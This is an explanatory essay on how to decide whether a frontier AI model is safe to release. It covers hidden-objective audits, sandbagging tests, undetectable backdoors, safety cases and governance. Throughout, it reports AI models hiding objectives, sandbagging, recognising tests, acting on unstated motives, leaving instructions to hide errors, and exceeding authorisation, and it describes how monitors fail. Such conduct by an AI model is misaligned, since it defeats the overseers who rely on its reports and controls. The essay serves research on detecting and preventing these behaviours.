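Researchers can try to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes how researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations during a test until it behaved as it did with real users. This is promising for developers, but it requires access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator may not have. The same paper notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise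 the evaluation. When that happens, the gate has to use its default for unclear cases.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Evaluators can also search for defects directly instead of relying on fixed tests. To measure how well this works, researchers plant a defect in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere did this with a model they had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that objective. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

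It is encouraging that three out of four teams found the defect. However, since the model did have a defect, the exercise could show whether auditors miss one but not how often they would report a defect in a sound model. The exercise also used only one model, and human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and gave it many more models to audit. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weights model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version flattered everybody, another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with other people, and a third subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests. Further training made all of them less likely to disclose their behaviour when asked.

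The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could chat with the target, usually had one other tool, and had to submit ten guesses at the end. Sheshadri and colleagues counted an audit as successful if any of the ten guesses was right, and ran 16 audits for each combination of target and tool.

| Additional tool | Does it use the target's internals? | Successful audits |
|---|---|---|
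| None, chat only | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the opening words of the target's replies | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an existing automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Changes to the target's activations meant to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

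The best tool still failed in 42% of audits, even though each audit allowed ten guesses and the model was known to have a defect. Results also depended heavily on how the defect got into the model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained on documents describing their behaviour and discouraged from confessing by the weaker method. It was 22.2% for models trained on examples of the behaviour and discouraged by the stronger method, and on these models no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which case is closer to a defect that arises by accident in a frontier model.

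Some tools made a large difference for particular targets. One group of models argued against proposed AI regulations when a conversation turned to specific legislation. With chat alone, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 attempts. It succeeded in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks activations into recognisable features, and in 14 of 16 with a model trained to describe activations in words.

In other cases the auditor had the evidence but did not understand it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The feature tool picked out features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. Petri's summaries described a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the auditor attributed this to sycophancy. A stronger auditor would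 probably do better in both cases. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that defects planted by narrow training may be easier to find than defects that develop more diffusely.

AuditBench has no sound models either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some, so its experiment is closer to the decision at a release gate. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain capability tests, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which. The sound models had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that did not affect their scores.

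In the first phase, the auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three sound ones. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models further. They caught the sandbagging model they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, while random guessing would get two or three right.

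At a release gate, the first-phase verdicts would have meant releasing one defective model and holding three sound ones. That is a poor record, though one team and five models are far too few to estimate an error rate. The team preparing the models was also trying to fool the auditors. Taylor and colleagues think this setup represents a malicious developer fairly well, and that accidental sandbagging might be easier to detect. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the auditors' methods mostly worked.

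### A limit on detection

Better tools and more time should improve these results. But computer scientists have proved that no practical method of detection can work for some models if certain standard cryptographic assumptions are true.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank checks the model on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor and kept its secret key, which lets it alter any application the model would reject very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

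In mathematical terms, the model is a classifier h that gives each input x one of two labels, +1 or −1. The dishonest company delivers another classifier, h̃, and keeps a key. For any x, the key lets it compute a nearby input x′ such that

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can tell h̃ from an honestly trained h. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes searches that would take impractically long.

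Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if the inspector can only submit inputs and see the outputs, a backdoor of this type can exist in any classifier, and the inspector cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and altered models disagree. If the inspector also has the weights and the training data, the backdoor can still be undetectable, but they prove this only for two simple training methods, one of which produces networks with a single hidden layer.

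The two results mean that nobody can truthfully promise a method that finds every backdoor in every model, and such a promise is least credible from an evaluator who can only send queries. But both results assume a malicious trainer and, like the security of modern encryption, depend on certain mathematical problems being too hard for any efficient algorithm. They are also about classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, whereas a language model writes open-ended text. The proofs therefore do not establish that an accidental defect in a language model is undetectable, or that the full-access result extends to frontier models.

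Even a developer that trains its own model would have to rule out tampering by an employee or an intruder. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest verifying that the training was carried out honestly, which would require evidence from the training process as well as the finished model. They also consider training the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt any backdoor, but prove that some backdoors would survive this.

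### Removing a defect without finding it

Two of the same researchers later helped to show that detection is not always necessary. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares its approach to handwashing, which removes germs people cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

The starting point is an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. For example, a program might add and subtract numbers, keep only the last two digits, and give wrong answers to a random 15% of problems. To find 7 + 5, a user picks a random number, say 20, and asks the program for 7 + 20 and 5 − 20. The correct answers are 27 and 85, because the program adds 100 to negative results, which turns −15 into 85. The user then asks for 27 + 85, which is 112, or 12 after dropping the first digit.

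The random number cancels out, so the answer is right whenever all three replies are right. Each attempt fails less than half the time, so the user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer. A saboteur who had planted a wrong answer to 7 + 5 would gain almost nothing, because the user hardly ever asks the program that question.

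Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that similar procedures can neutralise backdoors in machine-learning models, even undetectable ones. Some of the procedures clean one answer at a time, while others produce a whole new model. Neither kind requires access to the weights or trust in the trainer. But they work only if the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as one close to a straight-line relationship, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Some assumption about the correct answers is unavoidable. A user can break an addition question into random ones and combine the answers, but no known rule allows this for requests for medical advice or software. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real systems.

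Taylor and colleagues found some practical evidence of the same kind in language models. Further training on a single correct example from a capability test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model in their experiment. The training sometimes raised the scores of sound models too, so it could not reliably identify which models had been sandbagging. This matters much less to someone who needs to know how capable a model is, because the score after training is the useful one in either case. Training on examples from other tests did not work, and Taylor and colleagues caution that the sandbagging they planted may have been easier to remove than sandbagging that a model developed by itself.

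## What evidence could clear a model when tests cannot?

Makers of injectable medicines also have to release products they cannot fully test. A laboratory can check a vial for living microbes only by opening it, which ruins it, so the manufacturer tests a sample. Suppose that 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated and the laboratory opens 20. Each vial has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all 20 are clean is

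0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The batch would pass about 82% of the time. The usual target for these medicines is far stricter, at most one contaminated vial in a million. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would have to open about three million vials and find them all clean to support that target.

Regulators therefore allow some manufacturers to release a batch on the record of its sterilisation, without a sterility test on the finished vials. This practice is called parametric release, and it relies on a simple law about heat. At a given temperature, a fixed length of time, D, kills 90% of the microbes of a given type, and the same length of time again kills 90% of the survivors. If a vial starts with N₀ microbes, the expected number left after t minutes is

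N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

Suppose D, the time needed to kill 90% of the spores, is one minute for a very heat-resistant species, and a vial starts with a million spores. After 12 minutes, the expected number of survivors is 10⁶ × 10⁻¹² = 10⁻⁶ per vial, or one spore per million vials. The manufacturer validates its steriliser by putting sensors in the coldest spots and checking that the process kills test spores placed there. Once the steriliser is validated, a record of time and temperature is much stronger evidence about a batch than 20 clean vials.

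European rules restrict parametric release to medicines sterilised in their final sealed containers. Heat sterilisation would damage some medicines, so staff sterilise the ingredients and containers separately and fill the vials in a clean room. Contamination then depends on people, air and equipment, and no formula can calculate the probability that a vial is sterile from the record of a day's work.

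ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management, contains a general version of the rule. If an organisation cannot verify a product by measuring it afterwards, the 2015 edition requires it to validate the production process and revalidate it periodically. Welding is a common example, because testing a weld to its limit destroys it. A manufacturer makes trial welds, cuts them up to check them, and keeps to the materials and settings that worked.

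### What AI training lacks

To clear a model on evidence about its training, a developer would have to show that the training process reliably produces models without a particular defect. Nobody has shown this for a frontier model. In this respect, training is more like filling vials in a clean room than sterilising them with steam, where records of the process can be enough to release a batch.

A record that a model was trained not to deceive is weak evidence about the finished model unless it also covers everything done to the model afterwards. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to follow written rules against covert actions such as lying, withholding information and deliberately underperforming. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the rate of covert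 actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common again. In another experiment, later training aimed purely at performance brought back some of the deception.

Steriliser manufacturers also validate their equipment with spores that are harder to kill than anything likely to be in the vial. AI researchers have no equivalent, because the defects they plant for hidden-objective audits may be easier to remove than those that arise by accident. Each frontier model also comes from a larger or different training run than the last, whereas a steriliser runs the same cycle thousands of times.

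Developers can partly validate a process by trying it at a smaller scale. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs and evaluations. This is sensible, but the developer learns about the large run only if problems appear at the smaller scale too. Existing standards don't solve this problem either. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the AI-specific ones mostly address systems with a narrow purpose.

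### How a safety case works

Without a validated process, a developer has to combine several weaker pieces of evidence, and a safety case is a way to do this openly. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the history of safety cases in safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using them in decisions about developing and deploying models. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible. It asks instead for an argument that others can check, which would ideally put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe. It expects a full safety case could easily be hundreds of pages long.

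A safety case starts with a claim that is specific enough to be false, naming the model, the use, the period and the amount of risk. It breaks this claim into smaller ones that would together make it true, each of which needs evidence. It also lists the findings that would defeat the argument, so that readers know what to look for.

A coding agent might act outside its authorisation, for example by using a password it finds to open a server nobody asked it to touch. This concern is realistic. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on a model that the company decided not to release, partly because it went ahead without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

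The developer might claim that, over six months and a million tasks on one internal code repository, the agent has at most a 1% chance of causing serious damage by exceeding its authorisation. To cause such damage, the agent would have to attempt an unauthorised step, get past the limits on its access, and avoid being stopped in time, and the developer's argument covers all three.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
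|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely attempts an unauthorised step | Red-teaming, replayed coding sessions, records of its training | A training task that rewarded such steps, or signs that the agent behaves better when it recognises a test |
| The access limits stop nearly all attempts | Attacks on the limits by specialists and by the agent itself | An open route to the internet or to a stored password |
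| A monitor catches the rest before they do damage | Staged attempts hidden among ordinary sessions | Staged attempts that the monitor misses or reports too late |

Suppose the evidence suggests that the agent attempts an unauthorised step in 1 task out of 10,000, that the access limits stop 99% of attempts, and that the monitor catches 99% of the rest. A million tasks would include 100 attempts. One would get past the limits, and there would be about a 1% chance that the monitor missed it, so the claim just about holds.

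The multiplication assumes, however, that the access limits and the monitor fail independently. An unusual action may get past the limits because nobody thought of it, and the monitor may miss it for the same reason. If the monitor catches only 20% of the attempts that get past the limits, the chance of at least one uncaught attempt rises from 1% to about 55%. A capable agent trying to avoid detection would look for such actions. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how the two protections perform together, which separate tests cannot provide.

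### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applies this approach to reinforcement learning, but its guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company expects it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

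The guidelines have three technical parts that roughly match the rows of the table. Under alignment, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting loopholes. People and AI agents should review the training data, and developers should adjust the graders used in training to penalise cheating. Developers should also track how often models recognise tests and set levels of recognition that block further progress. Graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to hide its real reasons.

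Containment means isolating the model in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment. OpenAI recommends using versions of the model from partway through training to attack the sandbox and find gaps. For monitoring, it recommends detecting misbehaviour live and keeping records that nobody can edit afterwards, so investigators can trust them.

thezvi considers the list a good one but doubts that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model abandoned it for strategic reasons. That would be a significant improvement. In the coding example, 99 blocked attempts would be strong evidence about the agent's tendencies, and a log that recorded only successful ones would leave them out.

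In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm and so depends heavily on security and sandboxing during research. This is reasonable while a model stays in a sandbox, but a model released to do useful work needs wider access, so its safety case has to rest more on how it behaves.

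### The four claims at OpenAI

An assessment that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 tests that part of the argument. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, under limits on access that Apollo negotiated with the company. They will assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developer, which OpenAI and Apollo call subversion. According to thezvi, the assessment covers four claims:

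1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. If a model did engage in subversion, the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If assessors search test results and internal logs and find no subversion, that is weak evidence unless they would have noticed it had it been there. The other three claims therefore depend on the claim about detectability, which may be the hardest to establish.

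#### Whether training encouraged subversion

Evidence on incentives has to come from the training process. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model may not be enough. A scheming model, which covertly pursues its own goals, can escape detection if it chooses carefully when to act and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other circumstances. But it may have lacked one or both of these properties at some point in training, so a checkpoint (a version saved partway through) may reveal a tendency that later training hides. Apollo is very uncertain how often this would happen but thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training than in the final model.

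Checkpoints can show that a tendency appeared, but finding out why requires the training data and rewards. Suppose a model starts to fake obedience to protect its goals. One broken dataset might have taught it to do so, and the developer could repair that dataset. The problem would be much harder to fix if faking had a slight advantage across hundreds of training tasks. Apollo worries that a developer's staff will be under pressure to conclude that the cause is easy to fix.

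The record of changes made to a model's training also matters. If a model's written reasoning contains something alarming, its developer might add training examples with more agreeable reasoning. Doing this once may be harmless, but many rounds of it in effect train the model to produce reasoning that raises no alarm, even if nobody intended this. Apollo therefore wants developers to log what they saw at each intervention and what they did about it, although it concedes that nobody yet knows how much of this training is acceptable.

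In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) also found a way to measure directly whether a model does what its developer wants or what it believes the grader rewards. When the two coincide, a model that pursues only the grader's reward still does what the developer wants. To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents, one implying that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty. They used documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognise it as a test.

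Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers used checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. With an earlier checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the other copy did so 24% of the time. With a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%. The model had become much more sensitive to what it believed the grader rewarded.

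This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can create the wrong incentive. It does not show that the released o3 had the same problem, because the checkpoints came from a run without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The method is still promising for release decisions, because a developer could apply it at intervals throughout a run and investigate if the gap between the two copies grew.

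Ordinary training records can also contain warning signs. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had earlier found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. Testing the claim about incentives would mean checking whether attempts containing such instructions tended to earn higher rewards.

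#### Whether tests bring it out

The best evidence for the claim about evaluations would come from tests in which subversion is tempting and looks possible. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable design, in which the model works as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. The researchers also measure whether the model can distinguish the simulation from real use, which helps readers judge how far to trust a result that shows no sabotage.

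Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a summary of its tests of successive models, reports that in July 2026 Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models used for comparison. This is useful, but it clears the new model only if the older ones were safe. Apollo also found that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen, so tests of this kind probably cannot support a safety case alone. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), describes AI behaviour that undermines control as a major practical challenge to safety testing.

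#### What happened during internal use

Observing a model on real work avoids some of the problems of artificial tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build better tests. Logs from internal use can therefore defeat a safety case that pre-release tests seemed to support.

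Monitoring records can more easily justify holding a model than releasing it. If a monitor flags no attempts at misbehavior in 300,000 sessions, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 attempt in 100,000 sessions. But that limit covers only the kinds of attempt that the monitor can catch, and the same problem affects the graders of test results.

The assessors also need to define subversion before they look for it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. An agent that breaks out of a sandbox to finish its task has ignored its limits, but it may not have been working against OpenAI more broadly. A narrow definition that excludes such cases would make the claim easier to defend, but it would also leave out much of what worries people.

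#### Whether anyone would notice

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that its results depended on being able to read and trust that reasoning, and says the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason opaquely.

Models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. According to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at pleasing it in 39–42%, so in some cases the model acted on a motive it had not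 written down.

A model's activations are a second source of evidence. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI uses classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it covers. Activations are probably harder for a model to disguise than words. But such classifiers need training examples, and there are no confirmed examples of a frontier model scheming in earnest.

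The most direct evidence would come from staged attempts to subvert a task. Researchers could instruct or train models to do this in many ways, mix these sessions with ordinary ones, and count how many of the attempts the monitors catch. This would measure the detection rate for the methods the researchers thought of. The result would be more convincing if different people designed the attempts and built the monitors.

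OpenAI seems to regard detectability as fundamental. In late 2026 its leaders proposed that developers prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can monitor the model. This is a sensible place to start, because a developer that can no longer monitor its model loses most of its evidence for the other claims.

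### The risk of arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A serious objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The person writing a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, usually for an employer that wants to use it, and can easily collect supporting evidence without looking hard for flaws.

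The best-known example is a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. The Nimrod Review (2009), an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the fleet had flown for some 30 years. The work became a paperwork exercise, and BAE Systems, the manufacturer, left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

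AI developers could make the same mistake, since a model that has worked well for months can seem safe for much the same reason the Nimrod did. Apollo's impression is that alignment work during model development is already rushed and short of resources, which leaves little time to search for a defect that has caused no visible trouble.

The usual answer is to have someone independent try to break the argument. OpenAI's guidelines include "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a run has gone wrong and explain how. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would also review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. Experience with reviews of finished cases is limited, but *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes reviewers who wrote their own assessment, disputed some details and agreed that the risk was very low. Their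 disagreements are mildly reassuring because they suggest that the reviewers examined the argument closely.

Besides being independent, reviewers need the time and access to examine the evidence, and should have no reason to fear the consequences of rejecting it. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, which approved the work without reading the reports.

Setting the defeat conditions in advance also helps, because almost any single bad result can be explained away afterwards. A team that finds a larger gap between Højmark's two copies than it expected can blame the invented documents. If the team has already agreed that a gap above 20 percentage points stops the run, it has to stop the run before debating the cause. OpenAI has adopted some rules of this kind. Under its guidelines, a run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert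 in time. In its current monitoring, staff should pause an activity after a likely serious security violation unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

These rules are easiest to write for failures that somebody has imagined. A developer can partly cover the others by agreeing to suspend the clearance after any serious failure its evaluations did not predict, whatever the cause. Staff may disagree about whether a failure is serious, so the rule has to name someone outside the project to decide.

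## Who should sign the release?

Even a good safety case needs someone to read it, accept the remaining risk and permit the release. At the largest AI developers, that person is usually an executive of the company that wants to sell the model. European medicine law gives a similar job to a specialist with personal legal duties.

### Who decides at five developers

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can block or reverse the decision | Who hears about it |
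|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | The chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release, and the board can reverse a decision | The committee and the board, through regular reports |
| Anthropic | Staff experts, who draft a Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors | The board and the Trust, after the decision |
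| Google DeepMind | Teams that prepare the safety case | An internal governance body | Unclear | Government authorities, in some cases of serious unmitigated risk |
| Meta | Teams that assess the remaining risk | A leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI | Planned "risk owners" for each type of risk | Unclear | Unclear | Law enforcement, if xAI learns of an imminent serious threat |

The rows for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on the 2025 frameworks covered by *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and later versions may differ. OpenAI's row is based on its April 2025 framework. In May, before the planned rewrite, OpenAI (2026) still described that framework as the foundation of its approach.

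OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises leadership, which can reject its advice. The main check on leadership is the Safety and Security Committee. According to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the committee can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, says the committee is part of the Foundation's board and also oversees the for-profit business. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, chairs it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee in 2024, so he no longer helps review his own decisions.

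The committee can use this power to delay a release only if it learns of a problem in time. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the committee reviewing the safety assessment of the o1 model and receiving regular reports on later ones. But a power to delay is weaker than a requirement to approve, because the release goes ahead if the committee is busy or poorly informed. Outsiders also have little basis for judging the advice leadership receives, because the framework does not name the advisory group's members, as *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reported in April 2025.

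Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, as under earlier versions, two people decide jointly whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can proceed. They are the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. The policy has no rule for disagreements between them and gives the officer no special protection against dismissal, so it is hard to tell how much the second signature adds.

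The document they sign has changed more than the signatories. Under the earlier policy, they decided whether a particular model was below a capability threshold or had adequate safeguards. They now approve the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. The officer's duties include approving relevant deployment decisions, but the detailed procedure for joint approval applies to the periodic report.

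Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually hear about the decision afterwards. But they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case depends heavily on its models' marginal risk being low, meaning that they add relatively little to the danger other companies' models already create. This check is sensible because any developer can make that argument while the total danger keeps growing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the reports also let Anthropic signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

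The Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. This gives it considerable influence over who runs Anthropic, but replacing directors is a slow way to stop a launch planned for next week. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The July policy gives that committee no role of its own in approving releases.

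Anthropic still described its decision-maker more clearly than most. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025, Anthropic received 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Three other companies received 25%, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, received 0%. The gap between the median score and the best practice of any company was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Companies could probably close much of this gap without new research, because they can name a decision-maker without better ways to test models.

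### One person who signs

EU Directive 2001/83/EC requires a medicine manufacturer to always have the services of at least one Qualified Person. A Qualified Person must certify each batch in a register before it goes on sale, even under parametric release. The certification confirms that the manufacturer made and checked the batch in accordance with the law and the product's marketing authorisation, which is the official permission to sell it.

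The Directive normally requires a Qualified Person to have at least four years of university study in a subject such as pharmacy, chemistry or biology, and two years of practical experience. The Qualified Person can rely on other people's tests and inspections but remains responsible for the certification. If a Qualified Person neglects these duties, the authorities can begin disciplinary proceedings and suspend them from the role. National laws add other penalties, including criminal ones in some countries.

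Qualified Persons are often employees of the manufacturer, and their independence comes from the law rather than from working outside the company. A manager cannot lawfully release the batch without the certificate, and the manufacturer must tell the regulator immediately if it replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly. A company that dismissed one for refusing to sign could therefore face questions from the regulator. Neither OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group nor Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has comparable protection under the companies' frameworks.

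The main advantage of a single signatory is clear responsibility. If ten people approve a model, each may assume that somebody else has read the difficult part of the evidence. Even the Nimrod's independent adviser had not read the reports. One person who knows that investigators will ask about their signature has good reason to read the evidence first and to demand missing information before the deadline.

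But one signatory is also a single point of failure, because they may be tired, mistaken or afraid of losing their job, and nobody else has to agree. Personal liability discourages carelessness, but it can also make people too cautious, because a signatory suffers for releasing a bad product and rarely for holding a good one. A company might respond by looking for someone who is happy to sign.

A more basic limit of the comparison with medicine is that frontier models have no equivalent of an approved specification. A Qualified Person certifies that a batch matches a specification regulators have already approved. The holder of the marketing authorisation, usually a company, remains ultimately responsible for whether the medicine is safe and effective. Under OpenAI's standard, someone signing for a frontier model would have to decide both what "sufficiently minimize" means and whether the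 model meets it, which requires knowledge of biology, cybersecurity and machine learning that few people combine.

It would therefore be unfair to make one person liable for every harm a model later causes. It seems much more reasonable to make them personally responsible for facts they can check. They could certify, for example, that the evaluators tested the version the company will release, that the file includes every written objection, and that no serious incident remains unexplained. The chief executive could remain responsible for accepting the risk, but would have to base that decision on an honest file.

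### How much do extra vetoes help?

A company could instead require several people to agree. Suppose each reviewer catches a defective model with probability c and wrongly objects to a sound one with probability f. If there are k reviewers, they judge independently, and any one of them can block the release, then

share of defective models caught = 1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

share of sound models held = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

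The first formula works because a defective model gets through only if every reviewer misses the defect. If three reviewers each catch 60% of defects, all three miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of them, so together they catch about 94%. But if each reviewer also objects to 10% of sound models, all three approve only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of sound models, and the gate holds the other 27% or so.

The calculation for defects assumes that one reviewer's mistake has no bearing on the next reviewer's. This is unlikely if they all read the same report. Suppose that 75% of defects leave a visible sign in the report, and that each reviewer notices such a sign 80% of the time. Each reviewer still catches 60% of defects, because 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. But three reviewers together now catch only

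0.75 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 74%

No number of reviewers can raise this above 75%, because the other defects do not appear in the report at all.

| Reviewers with a veto | Defects caught, independent reviewers | Defects caught, same report | Sound models held, independent objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 41% |

When reviewers all read the same report, going from two reviewers to five catches only 3% more defects but holds 22% more sound models. Shared evidence can also limit false alarms if the reviewers all object to the same misleading result, but not if each has a different mistaken worry.

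The senior managers who could veto a training run under OpenAI's guidelines would tend to make the same mistakes if they all read the same safety case. The remedy is to give reviewers different evidence. One could examine the training records, another could search the logs from internal use, and a third could attack the model without first reading the developer's argument. Their mistakes would still overlap to some extent, but a defect missing from one source might appear in another.

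A second possible problem is that people work less carefully when they know that others will check too. As a rough estimate from the formula, three independent reviewers need to catch only about 26% of defects each to match one who catches 60%. Mild complacency would therefore not cancel the benefit of extra vetoes, but complacency combined with shared evidence might.

The company also has to choose between giving each reviewer a veto and requiring a majority vote. If two of the three independent reviewers must object before the company holds a model, they catch 65% of defective models and hold fewer than 3% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 100 of them defective, majority voting would let about 35 defective models through and hold 25 sound ones, while individual vetoes would let about 6 defective models through and hold 244 sound ones.

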